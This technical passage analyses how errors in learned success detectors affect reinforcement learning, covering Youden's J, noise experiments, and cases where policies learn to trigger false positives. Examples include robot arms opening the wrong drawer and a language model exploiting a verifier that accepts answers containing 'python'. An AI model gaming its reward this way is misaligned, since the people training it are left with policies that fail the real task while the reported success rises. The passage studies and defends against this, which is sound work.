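Let *y* be 1 if an attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The detector pays a reward of 1 with a probability equal to its recall when *y* = 1, and with a probability equal to its false-positive rate (FPR) when *y* = 0. One formula covers both cases:

$$E[\text{reward}\mid y]=\text{FPR}+(\text{recall}-\text{FPR})\cdot y$$

For a policy with success rate *s*, the average reward per attempt is FPR + (recall − FPR) · *s*, which for this detector is 0.05 + 0.85*s*. It ranges from 0.05 for a policy that never succeeds to 0.90 for one that always does. Because the average reward rises linearly with the true success rate, the policy with the highest average reward also succeeds most often.

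Most training algorithms also subtract a baseline, usually the average reward of recent attempts, so an attempt becomes more likely only if its reward is above the baseline. The table shows the effect for a policy that succeeds 1% of the time and has an average reward of 0.0585.

| Outcome | Expected reward | After subtracting the baseline | Same, with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.90 | +0.8415 | +0.99 |
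| Failure | 0.05 | −0.0085 | −0.01 |

The constant FPR is in both the reward and the baseline, so it cancels. The remaining signal is a perfect detector's signal multiplied by recall minus FPR (Youden's J), which is 0.85 here. This factor is the same for successes and failures.

The constant cancels only if every attempt gets the same number of verdicts. If the detector checks every frame and any positive verdict triggers the reward, a failed attempt that lasts longer has more chances of a false reward. The errors are then not random across whole attempts, even if they are random in each frame, and the policy can get more reward by staying in the scene.

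#### When J is positive, zero or negative

If J is positive, the detector accepts successes more often than failures, so successes receive more reward on average and training reinforces them. If J is zero, it accepts both equally often, and its verdicts can't help the policy learn to succeed. If J is negative, it accepts failures more often, and training reinforces failure.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived these three cases in *Rate or Fate?* for GRPO, an algorithm widely used to train language models, and then tested them. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs and randomly flipped the correct verdicts at fixed rates. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives its average score over five runs after 1,410 training steps.

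| False-positive rate | Recall | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 90% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 30% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model still learned something when J was 0.3, but it lost almost all of its ability when J was slightly negative. Rad and colleagues argue that noise with a positive J only delays learning, so that enough training would reach the same final accuracy, but their runs were too short to confirm this. Their theory also has an exception for training methods that penalise a policy for moving far from its starting point, as many do. The policy then settles at a success rate that depends on J, however long the training lasts.

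A capable detector can have a J of zero in some situations. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) studied a simulated task in which a robot arm closes a tap. When the arm's position in the image was close to its position in expert recordings, the detector judged every success and failure correctly. When the arm was far from the expert's positions, the detector accepted 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures, so its J was zero. A policy learning from scratch spends much of its time in such positions.

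### Low precision and useful rewards

As calculated earlier, about 85% of this detector's rewards go to failures when the policy succeeds 1% of the time. This seems hard to reconcile with a J of 0.85. (That the two numbers match is a coincidence.)

The two are consistent because learning depends on how an attempt's chance of a reward changes with its outcome. A success earns a reward 90% of the time and any particular way of failing earns one 5% of the time, so on average training makes that failure less likely. J doesn't depend on the share of attempts that succeed, so the direction of learning stays the same even if successes are rarer than they were in the test.

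The success rate does affect how fast the policy learns, because false rewards add noise. Suppose the algorithm compares attempts in groups of eight. At a success rate of 1%, a group yields on average 0.07 true rewards and 0.40 false ones. About 62% of groups contain no reward, so the policy has no differences to learn from. About four in five of the remaining groups contain only false rewards, and each of these groups makes some failed attempt more likely. These mistakes cancel out only over many groups.

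#### How many more attempts the noise costs

The cost can be estimated by asking how many attempts it takes to tell which of two slightly different ways of acting succeeds more often. If their success rates differ by Δ*s*, their average rewards differ by J · Δ*s*. The variance of a single reward is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average reward. The number of attempts needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the difference, so compared with a perfect detector it grows by a factor of

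$$\frac{q(1-q)}{J^2\,s(1-s)}$$

The table shows this for the detector above and for a stricter one with 60% recall, a 0.5% false-positive rate and a J of only 0.595.

| Success rate | Precision, J = 0.85 | Attempts needed, J = 0.85 | Precision, J = 0.595 | Attempts needed, J = 0.595 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 1.4 times | 99% | 2.4 times |
| 5% | 49% | 2.4 times | 86% | 2.0 times |
| 1% | 15% | 7.7 times | 55% | 3.1 times |
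| 0.1% | 2% | 67 times | 11% | 16 times |

At a 1% success rate, an experiment that would take 1,000 attempts with a perfect detector takes about 7,700 with the more lenient one. At 30 seconds per attempt, that is 64 hours of robot time instead of 8.

In their survey of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi report that some researchers advise choosing a verifier with high precision, while others advise choosing the one with the highest J. By this calculation, the detector with the higher J is the better of these two when the policy succeeds more than about 9% of the time, and the one with higher precision is better below that. This is another reason to base the threshold on the policy's current success rate.

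The factor compares averages, so it leaves out a risk within a single training run. If training happens to reinforce the wrong attempts early on, the policy may stop succeeding altogether. Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of training can't recover a behaviour the policy no longer produces, because it has no examples of that behaviour to reward.

### Why a data filter is less forgiving

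Averaging does not help in this way when the detector filters training data. At a success rate of 1%, 85% of the attempts that the lenient detector keeps are failures, and an imitation algorithm copies them with the same weight as the successes. It never uses the rejected failures, which reinforcement learning would use to discourage the same ways of failing. A policy that reproduced the filtered set exactly would still fail less often than the original policy (85% of the time instead of 99%), so repeatedly filtering and imitating a policy's own attempts could improve it.

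Gupta and Joshi report a similar contrast in language-model training without answer keys, where the model's most common answer to a question is treated as the correct one. A verifier with a precision of only 25% to 39% improved the results when researchers used its verdicts to weight the votes, but worsened them when researchers used it to discard answers.

When successes are common, detector errors do little harm to filtering. Du and colleagues used two detectors to select human demonstrations of a robot inserting a large gear, then trained one policy on each selection. The purpose-built classifier had a balanced accuracy of 99.1% on this task, and their fine-tuned Flamingo model had 95.0%. The policies succeeded in 33% and 30% of 100 attempts, respectively.

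Du and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that the difference in accuracy matters little. The evidence is weak because, with 100 attempts each, the true gap could be anywhere from about 16 points in favour of the classifier to 10 points in favour of Flamingo. The demonstrations also came from skilled operators, so the result doesn't show how well either detector would filter attempts by a policy that rarely succeeds.

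### Whether false positives cost more than false negatives

In the experiment by Rad and colleagues, two settings had a J of 0.3. The model solved 16.0% of the problems when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives. One reason to expect this small gap is that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the expected difference between a success and a failure is J/σ instead of J.

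At the model's initial success rate of 12.8%, σ would be 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives. Rewards are rare in the first case, so each one stands out, and the learning signal is more than twice as strong even though J is the same. The signals are equally strong at a success rate of 50%, and above that, false negatives do more harm. The calculation treats all problems as equally difficult, which they weren't, so it can explain the direction of the gap but not its size.

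The same reasoning fits the simulated robot training by Zhang and colleagues described earlier. A policy that already succeeded about half the time improved only with the detector that missed few successes. That detector also had the higher J for most of the run, so the type of error may not explain the improvement.

#### Evidence from games

In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue more strongly that false positives are worse than false negatives. They trained agents to play Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must do things in order, such as fetching a key before going to the door. All the agents received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, and some also received rewards for following written instructions. They computed these rewards from the game's internal data to control the errors.

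| Reward for following instructions | Learning score | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small false rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73% |
| Steps rewarded in any order | 0.051 | 17% |

A higher learning score means the agent reached the exit sooner. Huang and colleagues treat the agent without instruction rewards as the extreme case of false negatives, since it never gets credit for a completed step. That agent scored almost as well as the one with correct rewards, while both kinds of false positives severely lowered the score.

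These errors did real damage, but they weren't random. The false rewards were always in the same places, so an agent could learn to collect them. In the last row, walking to the door without the key earned a reward every time. The experiment is strong evidence that repeatable false positives are harmful, but it provides little evidence about random ones. The unrewarded agent also still had its exploration bonus, so missing rewards hurt it less than they would hurt a robot trained only on a detector's verdicts.

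#### The BiMI reward

Huang and colleagues then designed a reward to reduce false positives. Their starting point was Pixl2R, a model that scores how well the current image matches an instruction and pays a continuous reward for high scores. The new reward, BiMI (binary mutual information), pays at most once per instruction:

$$r=\max\left(\mathbf{1}[\text{score}\ge \hat q]-p(l),\,0\right)$$

The first term is 1 when the score reaches a threshold *q̂*, which the researchers set so that about 90% of known correct matches pass. The second term, *p*(*l*), is the share of recent positive verdicts that were for instruction *l*. For example, if the detector keeps giving positive verdicts for climbing a ladder, the reward for climbing ladders shrinks.

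They tested it in Montezuma's Revenge and two other simulated worlds, Minigrid and Crafter. The scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, binary | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
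| Pixl2R with BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Switching to a binary reward more than doubled the score in Minigrid but changed it little in Montezuma and Crafter. The frequency penalty helped in Montezuma and Minigrid but hurt in Crafter, where the agent has to repeat actions such as drinking to survive. Combining BiMI with the exploration bonus gave the best result in Montezuma, but in Minigrid the combination was barely better than the bonus alone.

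In Crafter, every agent that used Pixl2R did worse than one with no added reward, even though Huang and colleagues report a precision of 98% for Pixl2R on labelled Crafter examples. The 98% may be wrong, because the F1 score and recall they report imply a precision of about 62%. Huang and colleagues attribute the poor training results to situations missing from the test data. If they are right, even a correct 98% would be a poor guide to the rewards the agents received.

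### How much random error language models tolerate

Gupta and Joshi's survey covers 58 studies, many of which trained language models on deliberately corrupted verdicts. None of these results come from robots. A language model can easily generate thousands of answers to average out the noise in the verdicts, while a robot may have only a few hundred attempts.

Some models still learn when many of the rewards are wrong. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. In that study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. In a different study, flipping rewards for whole groups of answers at rates up to 15% lowered scores by less than 2 points, but flipping them for only 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3 to 4.7 points. J predicts the direction in most of these experiments,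 but not the size of the loss, which varies with the model and the training settings.

A policy may improve during training even if the verdicts are uninformative. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test when researchers trained it on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points when they used correct ones. Other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the model had already seen the test questions. A robotics group could check for a similar effect by training one policy on random verdicts as a control.

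Errors from real verifiers can also be mild. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of language models using software tests too weak to catch every bug. The errors weren't random, since a given bug passes the same weak test every time. But J was positive, and the models didn't learn to exploit the errors, as wrong programs that passed the tests didn't become more common in any family.

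### Whether a more accurate detector trains a better policy

If errors were random, a detector with a higher J on labelled attempts should train a better policy, at least for policies that succeed fairly often. Several robotics and simulation experiments have compared accuracy with training results, and most support this.

Baumli and colleagues compared CLIP-based detectors with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters in a simulated home. The larger detectors had better precision-recall curves on a fixed set of recordings, and agents trained on their verdicts earned higher true rewards on tasks held out from training. The true reward stayed below the detector's reward but kept rising with it. Within their training budget, the researchers saw no reward hacking, in which the detector's reward continues to rise while the true reward falls.

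However, a detector's size isn't a reliable substitute for its measured accuracy. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used prompted models as success detectors for two simulated robot tasks. Using a larger model either barely changed the trained policy or made it worse. Showing the detector the full video instead of five frames, or having it explain its verdict, also led to worse policies.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) measured the link between accuracy and training results more directly. They took versions of a model from different stages of its training to grade attempts from 1 to 5, and measured each version's average error on held-out recordings of three simulated tasks. They then trained policies using each version's grades as the reward. More accurate versions produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

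The RoboReward paper reports the same order on a real robot arm, in an experiment that started from a policy that rarely succeeded. Its model, RoboReward 8B, had a lower average error on the paper's benchmark (0.67 grades) than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (0.91 grades).

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
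| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the gap on either task between RoboReward and a person could be due to chance. The gap between the two models on the monkey task is probably too large to be due to chance.

Besides these grading models, Lee and colleagues trained a model in simulation to return only success or failure. Policies learned much more slowly from its verdicts than from learned grades. Policies did well with correct success verdicts from the simulator, so the difference must come largely from the learned detector's mistakes rather than from sparse rewards. Mistakes may do more harm in a binary reward because mistaking a near miss for a success changes a grade from 4 to 5 but changes a binary reward from 0 to 1.

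Liu and colleagues obtained better policies by changing which image the detector judged. They had a video model generate a successful attempt from the starting scene, then picked the frame of the real attempt that looked most like the end of the generated video. If no frame was similar enough, they gave a success reward of zero without running the detector. On three simulated tasks, the detector's verdicts were more accurate and the policies were better than when the detector judged the last frame of every attempt. Replacing the detector, GPT-5.5, with a much smaller model, Cosmos-Reason2-8B, made the policies much worse on all four tasks tested.

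These results are compatible with random errors but don't show that the errors were random. A policy can become more successful while learning to make a mistake that the detector accepts. In *CriticHack*, training on learned rewards made both successes and wrong-object failures more common, whereas training on the true reward increased only successes. Random errors in the learned rewards would only have weakened the effect of the true reward, so they are a poor explanation for the extra failures.

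## False positives that training makes more frequent

When a detector's false positives are random, every kind of failure earns the same reward on average, so a policy cannot increase its reward by failing differently. But if the detector accepts failures mainly when the robot has opened the wrong drawer, that mistake earns more reward on average than failing to open the right drawer, and training can make it more common.

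A learnable error is a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger. The trigger is whatever makes the detector label a failed attempt a success, such as a second drawer standing open. Training makes the error more frequent only if the policy already produces the trigger occasionally, because trial and error can only reinforce what the policy tries. Attempts with the trigger must also receive more reward than the attempts they would replace.

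Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with language models that shows both conditions. Researchers trained a model on arithmetic problems with a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". After training, the model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% when the verifier made no errors. When the trigger for wrong acceptance was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the extra reward was too small. The loss of accuracy varied with the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its advantage in reward.

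In another study in the survey, a model trained on a yes-or-no judge's verdicts collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly into giving empty answers. Because the outcome depends partly on luck, one successful training run is weak evidence that a detector is safe to train on.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri and colleagues, 2025), which *CriticHack* cites, shows formally that a learned reward can have a low prediction error and still lead to high regret. Regret is the true reward a trained policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Prediction error is an average over a fixed collection of attempts. If a trigger occurs in one test attempt in a thousand, a detector that gives a false positive every time loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, but the trigger can become more common once training starts.

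### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* provides the most detailed robot evidence. A simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer has opened more than 20 mm further. The researchers read these outcomes from the simulator, and the reward models had no access to them.

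The researchers started from a policy trained on demonstrations and fine-tuned it for 5,040 attempts per run. Some runs used Robometer's success probability at the end of the attempt as the reward, and others used the grade from RoboReward-8B. The control runs used the true completion, which is how far the middle drawer had opened as a share of 54 mm. They then tested all the policies on the same 512 random seeds. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of its test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

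| Reward | Runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

After training on Robometer's scores, the policy opened the wrong drawer almost as often as it succeeded (25% against 27%). Tracking only the success rate would have shown steady improvement. Under the true reward, wrong-object failures rose by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. All the runs used the same task, starting policy and training algorithm, so the learned rewards must have caused the extra failures. With three more runs each for Robometer and true completion, the gap in wrong-object failures between the two was 8.3 points (p = 0.0002).

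In a second study with a different starting policy and drawer layout, most new wrong-object failures came from attempts that had previously failed in another way. The researchers compared each attempt before and after training on Robometer's scores. Over five runs, 189 attempts changed from another kind of failure to a wrong-object failure, and only 45 changed from a success to a wrong-object failure. Another 302 changed from another kind of failure to a success. Training had mostly taught the arm to open drawers, often the wrong one.

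The recipe in the third row combines the step costs with the 0.6 stopping threshold. In a related experiment, Robometer's success probability crossed that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. It crossed the threshold about 60 steps earlier in the wrong-object failures, so these failures avoided more of the step costs.

The effect also appeared on a real arm. The researchers ran the starting policy and three trained policies per reward on a physical copy of the cabinet, without further training, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. The 95% interval for the difference between the two rewards is about 4 to 25 points. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with true completion, but the difference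 between the two rewards is too small to tell which leads to more success.

### How a good AUROC hid the problem

Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts, which most engineers would consider good enough to use. But its AUROC for distinguishing successes from wrong-object failures was 0.539, close to guessing.

Both figures can be true because the overall AUROC is an average over all pairs of a success and a failure. There were 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, which make 88 × 424 = 37,312 pairs. Only 88 × 72 = 6,336 of those pairs, or 17%, contain a wrong-object failure. If λ is the wrong-object share of the failures, then

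$$A_{\text{all}}=\lambda\,A_{\text{wrong}}+(1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

where each *A* is the AUROC of successes against that group of failures. With λ = 72/424 = 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.914 against other failures, this gives 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85. Even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Something similar happened in the second study. Robometer's AUROC was 0.813 over all the attempts collected there, but 0.372 when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures, which it tended to rank higher. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 were wrong-object failures.

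The researchers looked for the cause by scoring the same images with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell to about 0.01, so it does consider the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top one averaged only 0.60 and should have scored higher. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake by a smaller margin. Neither model reliably matched the drawer named in the instruction to the one opened in the image.

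### Which attempts become more common

A low AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures doesn't by itself explain why the failures became more frequent. For that, *CriticHack* uses a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point. Such training maximises

$$E[r]-\beta\cdot\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where *r* is the reward, π₀ the starting policy, π the new one, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two are. A large β means a strong penalty and therefore little change. The best policy under this objective produces each possible attempt with its old probability multiplied by *e*^(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

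Adding up all the attempts of one kind *c* gives that kind's new share:

$$\text{new share}_c=\text{old share}_c\cdot\frac{\text{average of }e^{r/\beta}\text{ within kind }c}{\text{average of }e^{r/\beta}\text{ over all attempts}}$$

When β is large, *e*^(*r*/β) is close to 1 + *r*/β, and the formula simplifies to

$$\text{change in share}_c\approx\frac{\text{old share}_c\cdot(\bar r_c-\bar r)}{\beta}$$

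Here *r̄*_c is the average reward for attempts of kind *c*, and *r̄* is the average for all attempts. A kind of attempt therefore becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. How fast it does so depends on how common it already is multiplied by the difference between the two averages. The same product predicted the damage in the language-model experiment.

On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Successes and wrong-object failures both scored far above the overall average, so training made both more frequent. The slightly higher score for successes did not stop wrong-object failures from increasing, because both kinds of attempt were mainly replacing the 69% of attempts that achieved little and scored about 0.18.

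With β chosen to match the gain in reward from training, the full formula predicted a rise of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. Over eight runs, the measured rises were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula may have underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures because it only reweights what the starting policy already does, while training can also create new behaviour.

Under stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the average scores. In one experiment, training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to an otherwise frozen policy. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts in one run, and successes fell from 12 to 4. An engineer would at least notice this problem from the drop in the success rate.

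### The same rule for yes-or-no verdicts

Most rewards in these experiments were graded, but a success detector gives a reward of 1 or 0, so the rule is simpler. The average reward for a kind of attempt is the fraction of those attempts the detector accepts. Training therefore makes a kind of failure more frequent when the detector accepts it at a higher rate than it accepts attempts overall.

Suppose 17% of a policy's attempts succeed, 14% are wrong-object failures and 69% are other failures. Suppose also that a detector accepts 90% of the successes, 80% of the wrong-object failures and 2% of the other failures.

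| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Acceptance rate | Accepted, as a share of all attempts | Share of accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.90 | 15.3% | 55% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.80 | 11.2% | 40% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.02 | 1.4% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 0.28 | 27.9% | 100% |

The false-positive rate is (11.2 + 1.4)/83, or 15%, and the balanced accuracy is 0.87, which is decent compared with published tests. But 40% of the accepted attempts involve the wrong object. The detector accepts wrong-object failures at a rate of 0.80, almost three times its average acceptance rate of 0.28, so training makes these failures more common.

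The reweighting formula shows how far this can go. Assume that the detector always gives the same verdict on the same attempt, and let *k* = *e*^(1/β), which is the extra weight that an accepted attempt gets. If *a*_c is the acceptance rate for kind *c* and *a* the overall rate, then

$$\text{new share}_c=\text{old share}_c\cdot\frac{1+(k-1)\,a_c}{1+(k-1)\,a}$$

| | Before training | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 | Limit as *k* grows |
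|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 31% | 44% | 55% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 23% | 33% | 40% |
| Other failure | 69% | 46% | 23% | 5% |
| Success rate reported by the detector | 28% | 54% | 79% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 15% | 35% | 64% | 100% |

The detector is the same in every column. Its false-positive rate rises because training removes the failures the detector rejects, leaving the ones it accepts. At *k* = 10, correcting the reported success rate with the error rates from before training would give about 86%, but the true rate is 44%.

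If the detector had instead accepted both kinds of failure at the same rate of 15%, its recall, false-positive rate and balanced accuracy would be unchanged. Successes would still rise from 17% to 44% at *k* = 10, but wrong-object failures would fall from 14% to about 9%. Acceptance rates for each kind of failure can distinguish this harmless detector from the harmful one, while the usual test scores and the policy's success rate are the same for both.

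The 0.80 acceptance rate for wrong-object attempts could also arise in two ways. If the detector accepts each such attempt independently with probability 0.80, successes are still accepted more often, at 0.90, and with enough training they would eventually replace the wrong-object failures. If the detector instead always accepts certain wrong-object attempts, for example those in which the drawer is wide open, the policy can concentrate on those and earn as much reward as it would by succeeding. Vision-language models usually give similar images similar verdicts, so the second case seems more realistic.

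### Checking a detector before training

An engineer can apply the rule before training because it needs only the starting policy's attempts. *CriticHack* runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores all of them with the proposed reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It also works on video from a real robot if a person labels the attempts. On the 120 hardware trials of the starting policy, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall, so the check would have given a warning there too.

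The hard part is deciding which attempts a failure could replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so the right comparison was with the overall average. A second task needed a different comparison. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of a similar red beside it. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy was a direct alternative to stacking the target.

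Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube from the second position, whether it was the target or the decoy. With the decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. The researchers predicted that training would increase decoy stacks, which rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. With the cubes swapped, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and target stacks 0.73. The researchers predicted no increase in decoy stacks, which fell from 18% to zero.

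The swapped arrangement shows that a detector with a known weakness can still train a good policy. The simpler version of the rule, which compares decoy stacks with all attempts, would have wrongly predicted harm here, because the decoy stacks' average of 0.52 was well above the overall average of 0.34. In a third arrangement, the target was in the first position and the decoy was sometimes near-red and sometimes blue. Robometer scored the red target clearly higher than a blue decoy, and this difference decided the outcome because the policy chose the same position for both decoy colours. Decoy stacks again fell to zero, as predicted. Success reached 84% or more in both harmless arrangements.

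The check was right in all nine studies in which the researchers trained the full policy. It predicted an increase in five of them and didn't in the other four. The researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. This is good evidence for the rule, but the studies overlap heavily, since they cover two simulated tasks and most use Robometer in some form.

The check also depends on someone naming the type of failure in advance. An engineer who labelled attempts only as successes and failures would have found nothing wrong with Robometer on the drawer task. Reading the failures that the detector accepts and grouping them by what the robot did would probably reveal the common triggers, but it can't reveal one that the starting policy hasn't yet produced.

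### Removing the reward for the wrong object

Training for fewer rounds doesn't solve the problem. In the second drawer study, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20 and 3.8 after 40. Success rose alongside them, so stopping early would have reduced both increases.

The researchers also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the correct instruction. This made the ranking worse, because Robometer gave attempts that opened the middle drawer higher scores for "open the top drawer" than for the correct instruction.

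Changing the images that Robometer scored lowered its average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the score for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. After each attempt, the researchers copied the simulator's state, moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and rendered the frames again for Robometer to score. If the instruction named a different drawer and the robot had opened only the upper one, the new frames showed no open drawer.

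Training on the re-rendered frames raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same changes as training on true completion produced. In the harmful stacking arrangement, success rose from 19% to 82% and decoy stacks no longer occurred. On the real arm, policies trained this way in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on Robometer's ordinary scores. Both sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

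Rendering the frames again without resetting the objects did not fix the problem, so the benefit came from the reset. A cruder rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. It would have denied reward to 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, because they had nudged another drawer farther than that. Training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts.

Re-rendering needs no labels, but it needs a simulator during training and addresses only one type of trigger. If the detector accepts a cube that the gripper is still holding below the tray's rim, moving the other objects back does not help, because the cube is the object the instruction names.

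### Training the reward model on failures

Policies also exploit errors other than wrong-object failures. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on 40 tasks, starting from random actions, with a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. They compared GPT-5, several Gemini models and specialised reward models with their own model, SOLE-R1, which writes out its reasoning at each step before giving a progress score.

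Policies reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks when trained with SOLE-R1, on 7 with GPT-5, and on 5 with Gemini. Policies trained with GPT-5 or Gemini often reached high estimated progress with almost no true success, which means they had learned behavior that the model wrongly scored as progress. When policies trained with SOLE-R1 failed, their progress scores usually stayed low instead, so they had too little reward to learn from.

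Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted each model's failures by their main cause.

| Main cause | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Couldn't tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Mistook a promising position for progress | 15% | 18% | 20% |
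| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

In the first row, for example, a model classified an object as lifted because the view of it was blocked. A policy can learn to block the view to earn reward. The errors in the second and third rows mostly withhold reward, which slows learning but gives the policy nothing to exploit.

Part of SOLE-R1's advantage seems to come from its training data. For simulated tasks, the researchers inserted random actions into expert demonstrations so that the model learned from actual mistakes. When they kept only successful recordings, some with sections played backwards, policies exploited the model substantially more. Reversed video was a poor substitute for actual mistakes, which is consistent with the earlier concern about edited failures in test sets. Removing the written reasoning instead made the scores flatter and noisier, and more policies failed for lack of reward.

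The results are encouraging, but they concern progress scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also now have stronger successors. Schroeder and colleagues warn that policies can still exploit SOLE-R1 in unfamiliar conditions.

### Rewording the prompt

An engineer who can't retrain a model can still change the instruction it receives. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* begins with a simulated robot that has to fit a nut onto a peg. Qwen3-VL-8B, used as a success detector with the plain task description, often reported success as soon as the robot picked up the nut. A policy trained on these outputs earned increasing reward but never completed the task.

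This detector did worse than chance on the task. On clips from three demonstrations, it accepted 0.6% of the successes and 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished. Because its recall was lower than its false-positive rate, training would have reinforced failure even if the errors had been random.

The researchers then had a second vision-language model rewrite the instruction up to 100 times. It received the current wording, its error rates and some of the clips it had led the detector to misjudge. A new wording replaced the old one if it improved

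$$\text{specificity}+0.01\cdot\text{recall}$$

Because recall has a small weight, the search puts avoiding false positives first, and an instruction that makes the detector reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. To avoid getting stuck on such an instruction, the researchers ran the search ten times per task and kept the best result.

| Task | False-positive rate, before and after | Recall, before and after |
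|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Fitting a round nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fitting a square nut on a peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

With the new wording, balanced accuracy on the can task fell from 87% to 84%, but the trained policy succeeded far more often. This is consistent with the new wording having removed false positives that the policy could learn to trigger, since the detector had been rewarding it for just picking up the can. It isn't proof, because a policy that rarely succeeds also benefits from fewer random false positives.

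Rewording generally improved policies in simulation, by up to 40% on some tasks. The test on a real arm covered only one task, putting a lid on a pot, with three runs. There, the policy trained with the new wording did about as well as one trained on the true outcome, and after roughly 100 attempts its success rate was 20% higher than with the original wording.

The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers chose each wording on the same clips they used to test it, and every "failure" among those clips was the unfinished part of a successful demonstration. None showed the robot moving the wrong object or dropping the right one. Some of the new wordings also relied on incidental details of the demonstrations. One wording for closing a box required the robot to lift the closed box off the table, which isn't part of the task. A false-positive rate measured on the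 policy's own failures would be much better evidence.

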